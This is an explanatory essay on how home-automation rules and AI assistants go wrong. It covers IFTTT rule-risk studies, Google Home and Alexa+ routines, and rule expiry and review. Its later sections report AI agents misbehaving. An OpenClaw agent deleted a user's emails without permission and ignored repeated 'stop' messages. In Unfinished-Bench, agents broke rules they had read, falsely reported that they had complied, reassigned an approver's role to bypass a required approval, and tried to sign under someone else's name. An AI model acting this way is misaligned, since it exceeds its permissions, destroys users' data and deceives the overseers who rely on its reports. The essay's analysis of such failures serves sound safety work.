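People may also leave out the properties that matter most. In McCall and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents rated home safety as an important goal. But when people described what their own automations were or would be for, fewer than 6% mentioned it. Comfort and convenience came up in 69% of the answers. The researchers think people expect safety without asking for it. About a quarter of the answers were too broad for software to test, such as wanting a home that is "comfortable and secure".

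Software can instead look for suspicious patterns, like the bug classes from 2019, without asking the user for any property. In the other part of their survey, McCall and colleagues explained four of 13 patterns to each of 273 people and asked them to pick which of four sets of rules contained each pattern. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. People found 83% of the cases in which different triggers led to the same action. For rules that lacked a natural partner, which is roughly the missing reversal, they found 30% on the first attempt and 46% on the second. A warning that a rule is "unpaired" would therefore mean little to many people, even with a definition and an example. A warning such as "Nothing will turn the light back on tomorrow" would probably work better.

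People didn't always object to the patterns either. Even for two rules with opposite effects at the same moment, only 41% said they would always want to avoid it, and only 31% said so for loops. For each pattern, at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" want it in their own home. Combining those two answers may make the patterns look more popular than they are, and McCall and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have seen the danger. But some patterns are often harmless. For example, a porch light that comes on at sunset and also when somebody arrives has two triggers for one action, and most households would be happy with it.

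### Which mistakes each method can catch

The table compares an echo of the porch-light request, a full read-back made from the stored rule, and a property. It assumes that the full read-back covers repetition, late arrivals and the end date, and that the speaker listens to all of it.

| Mistake | Echo | Full read-back | Property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant heard "seven" | Yes | Yes | Only if the light must be on between seven and eleven |
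| The rule repeats, but the speaker meant tonight | No | Yes | No |
| Nothing turns the light back on the next evening | No | Only if it describes the next evening | Yes, if the light must be on after dark |
| Another rule turns the light off earlier | No | Only if it covers the other rules | Yes, if the light must be on at that time |
| The visitor goes home and the rule carries on | No | Yes | No |
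| The daughter comes home to a dark porch | No | Yes | Yes, if the light must be on while someone is out |

The read-back is better at catching misunderstandings about what the speaker wanted, while the property is better at catching rules that interfere with each other. In the last row, both methods work only if someone has thought of late arrivals. Asking people to think harder doesn't seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues invited people after each task to describe any unusual cases they had considered, but on a task that needed two properties or six rules, every participant missed at least one case. Questions that separate candidate rules have the same limit, since one of the candidates must already contain the exception.

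But a property can cover more than the exceptions its author had in mind. If the father says in October that nobody should come home to a dark porch, the property still applies to his daughter when she starts a job with late shifts in January. The assistant could have mentioned people being out when it read the rule back in October, but he might reasonably have replied that nobody ever was. The assistant could also suggest the property itself.

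But users can forget exceptions to a broad property too. If the daughter goes on holiday for two weeks, she counts as out, and the porch light stays on from sunset to sunrise every night. AutoTap would not flag this, because the rules satisfy the property.

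## Risky and forgotten rules: 732 applets installed by 28 people

*How Risky Are Real Users’ IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined rules from people's own accounts, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from rules that people wrote or judged for a researcher. In April and May 2018, the researchers recruited 28 IFTTT users through online home automation forums, and a browser extension copied each person's applets, as IFTTT calls its rules. The accounts held 732 applets, an average of 26 each. A few applets had several actions, so the researchers split the 732 applets into 743 rules, each with one trigger and one action.

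### Secrecy and integrity violations

A secrecy violation occurs when a rule gives information to people who couldn't otherwise get it. For example, a rule that posts to Facebook whenever there is motion at the front door could let all the owner's friends work out when she gets home. An integrity violation occurs when a rule lets people control something they couldn't otherwise control. If a rule unlocks the house when an email containing a certain word arrives, anyone who guesses the word can get in.

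Software can look for both without knowing anything about the household. Researchers first label every trigger and action with the people who can observe it and the people who can cause it. A rule then passes if it meets two requirements:

secrecy: everyone who can observe the action can also observe the trigger

integrity: everyone who can cause the trigger can also cause the action

The porch-light rule passes both tests because the time is public and the researchers count the clock as a trustworthy source. But neither test covers the risk that the daughter will come home to a dark porch.

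In 2017, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, applied this method to 19,323 different rules that IFTTT users had published for others to copy. They found a possible violation in 49.9% of them, or 37.0% after leaving out rules that are a problem only in some circumstances, such as one that saves a file to a folder that may or may not be shared. They also checked a random sample of 200 flagged rules by hand and couldn't think of a realistic harm for slightly more than a third.

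### What the flags meant in real accounts

The published rules came with no information about how people used them, but Cobb and colleagues could read the titles people had given their installed rules and ask about some of the details. Their automated analysis, which used updated labels, flagged 423 of the 743 rules (57%), so installed rules looked no safer than published ones. That assessment changed when the researchers considered what each flagged rule could do in practice.

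| | Secrecy | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules flagged by the software | 269 (36%) | 319 (43%) |
| Rules that still looked risky in context | 25 (3%) | 61 (8%) |
| Of those, rules the researchers couldn't assess | 11 | 40 |

(The paper gives 8.6% for the second integrity figure, but 61 of 743 is 8.2%.)

The software flagged many rules because the labels couldn't capture relevant details. A rule that adds a row to an online spreadsheet might leak private information if other people can open the file. The researchers asked about 41 rules that used online storage, and the owners said nobody else had access to any of the files. Of the 319 rules flagged for integrity, 204 only wrote to a log or notified the user. One harmless rule that was flagged sent its owner the weather forecast at seven each morning.

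Even the lower figures may be too high. The rules in the last row of the table set off another automation outside IFTTT, and the researchers treated them as risky because they couldn't see what it did.

Four participants described problems, none of which was a secrecy or integrity violation. One man was at Disneyland when he switched on his phone's location settings. The first reading still placed him at home, and his door unlocked. Another had set up a rule wrongly and flooded his Twitter account with posts.

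Almost all participants (96%) thought their applets were safe and worked as expected. Six became more cautious after the researchers explained the two kinds of violation. However, 27 of the 28 were men, and all 28 were keen enough on home automation to read forums about it. Cobb and colleagues note that people who have had a bad experience may be less likely to take part in such forums. Someone who speaks a rule in passing may also give it much less thought than these users gave theirs.

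The questionnaire also asked whether particular applets could cause trouble if the owner forgot they were on, whether people deleted applets that weren't much use, and whether they had ever turned one on for a single occasion. The paper doesn't report the answers. The nearest evidence comes from two participants. A woman stopped using an applet that recorded her door lock in her calendar, because the entries got annoying. A man found an unwanted Facebook post and couldn't tell which of his applets had made it.

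### When risk is a reason to refuse

An assistant that refused every flagged rule would have blocked 423 of these rules to stop at most 86 that might do harm, or about four harmless rules for each risky one. It also wouldn't have checked for the wrong location reading that opened the door.

It seems better to consider the worst a rule could do when it fires, and to whom. The table does this for four rules from the study. The last column gives untested suggestions.

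| Installed rule | Who could suffer | Can anyone undo the harm? | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spoken phrase turns on the lights | Hardly anyone | Yes | Store it |
| A spoken phrase disarms the outdoor alarm | The household, if a burglar shouts the phrase from outside | Probably not | Refuse, or require confirmation on a phone |
| The garden irrigation comes on | The owner, if it runs in freezing weather | Only with costly repairs | Store it with a minimum temperature |
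| A journal entry records when a named person is present | That person | Not once somebody has read it | Ask whether the person knows, and refuse if it's meant to be secret |

Cobb and colleagues note that some owners would accept the alarm rule, for instance because their speaker is out of earshot of the street. A warning may be enough in that case, and the irrigation rule needs only an extra condition. Refusing a rule outright makes most sense when the harm is serious and irreversible and no safer version would work.

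*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The user would sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether they are reversible. The agent would act alone in some tiers and ask first in others. If the user isn't there to answer, it would hold the decision for them or decline. This works well for buying a plane ticket, but a rule that unlocks a door at night needs the user's permission when the assistant stores it.

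Those example tiers don't account for who bears the risk. A man can accept a risk to his own garden, but it's much less clear that he can accept one for a babysitter. In the IFTTT accounts, 162 rules (22%) were especially likely to respond to what other people did, and the automated analysis had passed 53 of them. One participant's rules flipped a switch when certain phones joined or left his Wi-Fi, and one rule's title showed that a phone belonged to a babysitter. Cobb and colleagues had no reason to think anyone in the study was spying, but they warn that an abusive partner could use the same rules. They didn't ask the people being monitored for their views.

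To fix the porch-light rule so that the light turns off only "if everyone is home", the software would need the daughter's location. IFTTT records each time a rule runs, so this rule would also give her father a list of the nights she came home late. A motion sensor that lights the porch when anyone approaches would need much less information about her.

### How a rule outlives its purpose

A rule can be harmless when someone creates it and become risky later. Surbatovich and colleagues imagine a woman on a road trip who sets up a real IFTTT rule that publishes every photo she takes. She forgets to remove it when she gets home, and then photographs her passport.

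The porch-light rule could become outdated in several ways. If the father wanted the porch dark for a visitor, the rule keeps running after the visitor leaves. If the daughter moves out but the software still counts her as part of the household, a rule that turns the light off only when everyone is home will never turn it off again. If somebody replaces the lamp, the rule may control nothing.

A smart plug can cause worse trouble, because the rule refers to the plug, not the device plugged into it. A rule that turns off a lamp at eleven will also turn off a freezer if someone plugs that in instead. Surbatovich and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to work out which rules affect a room's temperature, since a switch might control a heater, a fan or something else.

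Old rules can also set off newer ones. Surbatovich and colleagues didn't know which rules individual people used, so they drew 500 random sets of 30 published rules, favouring popular ones. The sets contained an average of 1.2 chains in which one rule could start another. Someone who adds a rule today may therefore get an unexpected result from one they set up years ago.

Changing circumstances also came up in *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, for which He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 smart-device owners in July 2018. One family's schedules were "so crazy" that their thermostat couldn't learn them. Another owner kept having to change settings that her thermostat had learned from her husband. The paper suggests that a home should forget a visitor's preferred temperature when the visitor leaves, which it might detect from less motion in the guest room or fewer phones on the network.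 The same signals could end a porch-light rule made for a guest.

Rules can also disappear too soon. One owner had to completely reprogram a thermostat after a 45-minute power cut. Even when the rules survive, the porch-light rule misses its event if the power is out at eleven, so a light that comes back on at ten past could stay on until morning. He et al. suggest that the software should work out which rules would have run during the outage.

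Neither survey followed households over time, and 59 of the 72 device owners had never written a rule, so the surveys can't show how many rules people leave running after they stop needing them, or for how long. But people could easily leave an outdated rule running, because it triggers automatically and usually nothing prompts them to reconsider it.

### Trace2TAP: learning from people who undo a rule

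When people keep reversing what a rule does, the rule may no longer fit. *Trace2TAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2020) records sensor readings and what people do with their devices by hand, then suggests rules that would have done roughly the same things. Once a rule is running, the system also looks for times when someone undoes the rule's action shortly afterwards, and proposes a change to the rule. The user decides whether to accept it.

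The change might delete the rule, alter a setting or add a condition. Suppose a rule has fired *m* times and someone has reversed *k* of those firings. The software searches for conditions that meet two requirements:

good firings kept / (*m* − *k*) ≥ a chosen minimum

reversed firings prevented / *k* ≥ a chosen minimum

In an early trial, one person had a rule that turned off an office lamp when the door had been closed for three minutes. This worked when they went home, but they also closed the door to concentrate, and then had to turn the lamp back on. After this happened several times, Trace2TAP suggested adding the condition that the sensor detected no motion.

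The main field study ran in seven other offices for about four months, from November 2019 to March 2020. Five of the occupants were computer science academics, and two were staff without technical expertise. They operated their lamps and other devices by hand 4,405 times. The system found 18 actions to automate and generated 1,578 possible rules, which it sorted into 71 groups by similarity. People looked through the groups and chose 32 rules, covering 16 of the 18 actions. The typical choice ranked second in its group.

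On average, a chosen rule would have reproduced only 57% of the actions the person had performed by hand. People often wanted more than one rule for the same action, each for a different situation. One participant chose a rule that would have turned on her lamp much more often than she had, because she often forgot to. People's past behavior is therefore an imperfect guide to what they want, which is a good reason to let them choose.

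Zhang and colleagues planned to test the repair feature next, but the pandemic cut the study short. People in the seven offices could find rules they liked among the suggestions, but the only evidence on whether the system can keep those rules up to date is the experience of the early trial.

Trace2TAP would probably handle the daughter's late shifts better than the visitor's departure. If she gets home at half past eleven and switches the porch light back on, the software could suggest the condition "if everyone is home", provided that it counts a change half an hour later as a reversal. If she manages without the light, the software has no correction to learn from. When the visitor leaves, the family may also have no reason to touch the switch. The light keeps going off at eleven, and the software can't distinguish a rule the family likes from one they have forgotten.

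### Expiry dates, reviews and removal

The proposal by Kochar and colleagues, from October 2026, would deal with leftover rules more directly. It includes three settings for what an agent may do after it finishes a task:

- The strictest removes the agent's access and its scheduled jobs as soon as the task is done.
- A milder one lets the agent stay, but stops it from monitoring, running scheduled actions or starting conversations unless the user asks.
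- The mildest lets it act unprompted within its original job, but not take on new devices, roles or access.

The strictest setting suits someone who wanted the porch light off just for tonight, since the job disappears after it runs. A nightly rule has no natural end, so the assistant would still need to find out when it should stop.

The middle setting would presumably let a nightly rule run because someone asked for it, but it would block a message in March to check whether anyone still needs the rule. It would also stop software like Trace2TAP from monitoring for reversals. A household that wanted help with old rules would have to allow some unprompted activity.

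Kochar and colleagues built working examples of several of their controls. In one, a productivity assistant gains an email tool and a behaviour tracker through an update six months after the user signed up. The software compares the new tools with a record of what the user agreed to, and leaves them off until the user approves. A home assistant could treat changes to devices the same way. If someone renames a plug from "lamp" to "freezer", the assistant could suspend the old rule until somebody confirms it. The examples show that such controls are feasible, but the researchers didn't test them in households.

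An expiry date needs no monitoring and works even if everyone has forgotten the rule. But it also ends rules that people still want, and its effect depends on which other rules the assistant has stored. If the rule that turns the porch light off expires but the sunset routine that turns it on doesn't, the light stays on all night. With a heater, that could be dangerous. Rules that start and end the same sustained action should therefore expire together, and the software should switch the heater off before its rules expire.

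Periodic reviews avoid ending a useful rule without warning, but they interrupt people. Some invented numbers, like those used earlier for LookOut, show the problem. Suppose a review costs 1.5, each unwanted firing of a lapsed nightly rule loses 2, and a rule lapses about once a year. If the assistant asks every *n* days, a lapsed rule runs for about *n*/2 nights before anyone catches it, so:

average loss per day = 1.5/*n* + (2 × *n*/2)/365

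This is lowest when the assistant asks about every 23 days. If an unwanted firing loses only 0.1, the best interval is about 105 days. The people in the IFTTT study had 26 applets on average, so asking about each one every 23 days would mean more than one question a day.

The assistant could ask about all the rules in one short list every few months, and sooner about any that could do serious damage. It could also wait for a sign of change, such as a phone that has been away from the house for a month. But that again means tracking the people who live there, including some who never agreed to it.

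Sometimes the speaker knows when the rule should end. A father who wants the porch dark for a visitor probably knows which day the visitor is leaving, so the assistant could ask for that date when it stores the rule.

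## Assistants that keep acting between conversations: Google Home, Alexa+ and OpenClaw

An assistant can also make a request last without building a rule. It can save the speaker's words as a standing instruction, which is text that a language model interprets afresh each time the assistant acts. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* gives an example from the chat tool in the Google Home app. A user can say "Don't mention vehicles in my Home Brief", and the instruction then applies to the summary of camera footage that the software writes each evening.

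### A case nobody foresaw

Suppose an ambulance stops outside the house. A fixed rule that removes every clip labelled "vehicle" would leave it out of the summary. A model might include it, because the family probably didn't have ambulances in mind, or it might follow the instruction literally. Nobody can tell which by reading the instruction, and the model's behavior could change when the company updates it.

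A fixed rule for the porch light has the same problem. Suppose a neighbour slips on the front steps at 10:55, and people are still helping him when the rule turns the light off at eleven. A model told to "turn the porch light off at eleven, within reason" might leave it on, but only if it has access to a camera or a motion sensor. With only a clock, it would probably turn the light off too. It could also make mistakes on ordinary nights, such as leaving the light on until morning because a moth set off the sensor.

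A fixed rule is much easier to check in advance than a saved instruction that a model interprets. The household can read the rule's trigger, condition and action, and software can test it with every combination of who is home and who is out. Users can check what Ask Home has saved by saying "What do you remember?", but the saved text doesn't show what a model will do with it. Trial runs can miss rare mistakes. If a model misapplies an instruction one night in 50, 30 trial nights would reveal no mistake about 55% of the time.

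Some products combine the two methods. A Google routine can include a custom action, a typed command that the voice assistant carries out when the routine runs. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, available since January 2025, work similarly. The user stores a prompt and a time, and a model interprets the prompt at that time. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes the opposite combination, in which what appears on camera starts an automation. A model presumably judges the trigger, but the action is fixed. That seems safer for a home, because if the fixed action is to turn on the porch light, a misjudged image can't unlock the door.

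### How Google Home creates a rule

Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini for Home. Grush (2026) reports in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* that the new assistant was still in early access in December 2026 and that Google will end support for the old one on speakers and displays in August 2027.

What people can set up in Google Home depends on whether they use a speaker or the app. A speaker accepts a one-off delayed command such as "turn off the lights in 10 minutes", an example from Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*. But Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* doesn't list creating automations among the assistant's features. To create one, the user opens the Google Home app and types or speaks a description.

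The app's Help me create tool then generates the automation and displays a short overview. The user can tap "Ask again" to start over, or continue to a screen where they can edit each starter, condition and action. The automation takes effect only after they tap "Save". If it contains an error, such as a device that the home doesn't have, they can save it but can't activate it until they fix the error. Google's instructions don't mention clarifying questions, and Google advises users who get an unhelpful result to write a more specific prompt.

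One of Google's sample prompts begins "At 11 pm when someone is home, turn off lights". If the rule included the porch light, it would turn that light off while the daughter was still out, because her father, asleep upstairs, satisfies the condition. Even if the overview reproduced the condition exactly, he would still have to notice that the wording was "someone" and not "everyone".

Google has changed how much its assistant asks and confirms. According to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026), a November 2026 update lets Gemini ask which device the user meant when several match. Earlier that year, Google (2026) announced changes to reduce "unnecessary questions" and shorten spoken confirmations. The assistant now says "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM". Neither version mentions the day or whether the alarm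 repeats, so the shorter one makes mistakes no harder to catch. The same release notes mention a fix for confusing morning and evening when setting alarms, so the assistant may misinterpret "eleven" even when the meaning seems obvious.

The November update also added early-access tools that let people's own AI agents create and change household automations. If an agent saves an automation on its own, the household might never see the overview.

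### How Alexa+ creates a rule

Amazon reverses the order. According to its *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, Alexa creates and saves a routine from the user's spoken description, then notifies the user, who can immediately add, change or delete actions. For the porch light, this might work nearly as well as a read-back, because the rule won't run until eleven and the father has time to correct it. But the notification would have to include the whole rule, and he would have to check it.

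Alexa can also suggest a routine when a user describes a problem. Amazon's *Start here: your guide to the first 31 things to try* gives the example of a user who says they struggle to wake up when it's dark.

Some routines don't start with a request. Amazon's *What Is Frustration-Free Automation?* describes a feature that looks for devices that could work together. If someone installs a smart bulb on the patio, Alexa may create a routine that brightens it whenever a nearby camera detects motion, and notify the user afterwards. *Google Home throws smart home newbies a bone with 'suggested automations'* (Kerns, 2026) explains that Google introduced ready-made automations in July 2026, but people have to choose them and switch them on. A routine that Alexa adds unprompted could easily conflict with a rule that keeps the porch dark after eleven.

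### Finding and removing a rule

Amazon's *Update Your Alexa Routines* and *Delete an Alexa Routine* direct users to a list in the Alexa app. Google has a similar list. The table compares the two systems.

| | Google Home | Alexa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of a spoken rule | Before saving | After saving |
| Where rules appear | Automations tab, marked active or inactive | "Your Routines" in the app |
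| Editing | In the app | By voice just after creation, or in the app |
| Deleting | In the app, after stopping the rule if it is running | In the app |
| Finding out what ran | The home's history in the app | Asking "Why did you do that?" |

Alexa answers the question in the last row with a short explanation, which can cover recent routines, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened*. That would help a daughter who is on the porch when the light goes out, but probably not one who gets home half an hour later. She might have to search a long list, since an account can hold up to 200 routines (Amazon's *What Can You Do with Alexa Routines?*).

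Google's app also displays the next five scheduled automations. This could remind people of a nightly rule they had forgotten, but it leaves out rules triggered by a door or motion sensor and each person's private routines. Some rules may not appear in the app at all. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that, since September 2026, Google Home has hidden routines that another company's app marks as private. The change reduces clutter, but someone trying to find out why the porch is dark can now search the whole list without finding the cause.

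Google warns that automations are "for convenience only" and that people shouldn't create any that could cause injury by failing to start or stop. A heater with no rule to turn it off clearly falls under that warning. A light over icy steps arguably does too, although few people would see it that way when asking for the automation.

### The inbox incident of February 2026

An agent with a standing instruction can do more damage than an automation that controls a porch light. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can work around the clock. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, connected it to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

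By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting messages without asking. She tried to stop it from her phone but couldn't, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

Yue said that her instruction got lost during compaction, when the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. The software does this because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The problem would not have shown up with a small inbox, because the conversation stayed short enough to keep in full.

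Other people can confirm only part of this. Yue's screenshots support her account that the agent ran commands to clear out the inbox and continued after she objected. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it three times to stop. One command included a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep list". But she supplied the screenshots herself, and they can't show why the agent started deleting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses more cautious wording, stating that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. It attributes the explanation to her and relies on a single news article. Neither source shows how many messages were lost or whether she recovered them. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its trash for 30 days, so she may have got them back.

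Her explanation, that the summary dropped the instruction to wait, plausibly accounts for why the agent started deleting, but not for why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop. The software may have held those messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. In either case, she needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on the model reading a message.

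If the summary had already replaced the earlier conversation when the agent wrote its keep list, the task and some of its exceptions had survived, and only the requirement to ask first had been lost. Anyone who read such a summary quickly would miss the omission.

### What cancelling leaves behind

Even if the agent had obeyed the first "stop", the messages it had already deleted would still have been in the trash. Chen (2026), in *Richard*, describes a prototype voice assistant for Android phones that makes this distinction explicit. Richard's tasks run on a server and continue after the conversation ends, so the user has three separate controls:

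- Ending the conversation closes the voice connection, but the task continues.
- Muting changes the notifications, but the task continues.
- Cancelling asks the task to stop, but doesn't undo changes it has already made in other services.

A spoken "stop" could mean any of these, and for a porch-light rule it could also mean "skip tonight" or "delete the rule". If the light goes off at eleven and the father cancels the rule at five past, the porch stays dark, because switching off is a sustained action. The assistant should offer to turn the light back on when it confirms the cancellation. To do that reliably, it needs a record of what the rule changed and what the setting was before. Richard does part of this by keeping receipts for the changes it makes to a to-do list. But some effects can't be undone even with a record, such as a door having stood unlocked for an hour while the house was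 empty.

Richard is also cautious about changes to a task. If the user adds a requirement while the task is running, the software records it, finishes the current attempt under the old requirements, and asks for confirmation before starting again. This makes sense for a program that writes a report, since the user always knows which version they are getting. It would be dangerous for a program that manages an inbox, because "don't delete anything" would take effect only after the deletions were over. An assistant should therefore pause as soon as the user adds a restriction.

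The evidence from Richard is thin. Its handling of changed requirements worked in a scripted test with a simple stand-in program. Chen also gave Richard a real programming task twice. The first attempt failed because the outside AI service didn't respond, and Chen's test procedure cancelled the second after more than twelve minutes. Neither attempt had produced any files, so there was nothing to undo after the cancellation.

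### Agents that read a rule and break it

Keeping an instruction in the model's context doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to pay out a research grant, but the payment needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to give the second, so the right response was to do what it could, stop and report back.

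The researchers wrote 97 such scenarios, set in seven invented organisations. In one version of each, the rule appeared in an internal document that the task referred to, and in another, the user stated it in the request. The agents did each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, they had instructions to finish the task, and the software sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. The table gives the average share of tasks in which 12 openly available models broke the rule.

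| Where the rule was | Without pressure | With pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Without pressure, six models broke the document rules in at least half of the tasks, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2%. With pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

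In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had seen the rule's text before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. On the grant task, one model noted that an emergency option was only for re-sending payments that the bank had returned, and then used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model still refused to pay after all six reminders.

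Half of the extra violations happened before the first reminder, when the agent had only its opening instructions to finish the job. A household assistant with similar instructions could behave the same way even if no one reminds it.

The agents' own reports are an unreliable record of what happened. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 violations, all on tasks where the agent had followed the rule when it wasn't under pressure. In 60 reports, the agent falsely claimed that it had complied. In 67, it admitted the violation, sometimes with a justification. In most of the rest, it described the action without mentioning that it broke a rule.

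These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in everyday work, because every task was designed to force a conflict. Lee and colleagues also tested only one agent program and no proprietary models. But the low rate for rules in the user's request makes Yue's explanation a little more believable. Although her agent and task were different, the model would probably have followed her instruction if it had still been in the model's context.

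A household's standing instructions may be closer to the document rules. If a father tells the assistant in October never to leave the porch dark while someone is out, an agent that looks this up during another task in March reads it in a file rather than in the request. I suspect a model would then give the instruction less weight, but nobody has tested this for home assistants.

### Where to keep a restriction, and what should enforce it

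The simplest protection against compaction is to exclude certain text from the summary. The agent program in Lee and colleagues' tests always kept the first message, which contained the task. That might not have protected Yue's inbox, because her instruction began "Check this inbox too", which suggests that it came partway through a conversation. It would be safer to store lasting restrictions separately and give them to the model in full every time it acts.

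The model could still disregard them, as the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* did, so important restrictions need a program to enforce them. Chen makes a similar distinction between permissions, which programs enforce, and written procedures, which only guide the agent. The inbox agent could have had permission only to read messages and suggest deletions, while a separate program deleted only the messages on a list that Yue had approved. Yue would then have lost no messages even if compaction had erased her instruction. She would have to approve particular messages, because a general "yes, go ahead" meant for ten emails could be applied to ten thousand.

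The agent must also be unable to change or override the restriction, because a block it can override is little better than a written request. One model in *Unfinished-Bench* couldn't merge some code without a particular person's approval, so it used an emergency option to give that person's role to someone who had already approved. On a different task, the same model tried to sign under somebody else's name. When the software rejected the signature, the model found an emergency option that released the orders anyway.

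Home software already enforces some limits. Google leaves certain actions out of its routines because they require two-factor authentication, such as a PIN. A model that misunderstands a request therefore cannot add those actions to a routine.

A similar limit would let a household use a standing instruction for the porch light without relying entirely on the model. The model could decide when to turn the light off, based on visitors, accidents on the steps and anything else it can detect. A fixed program would check each command and reject "off" while anyone was still out. The program would also need a rule for when it can't tell who is home. If it uses phones to track who is home and the daughter's battery dies, it should count her as out and leave the light on.
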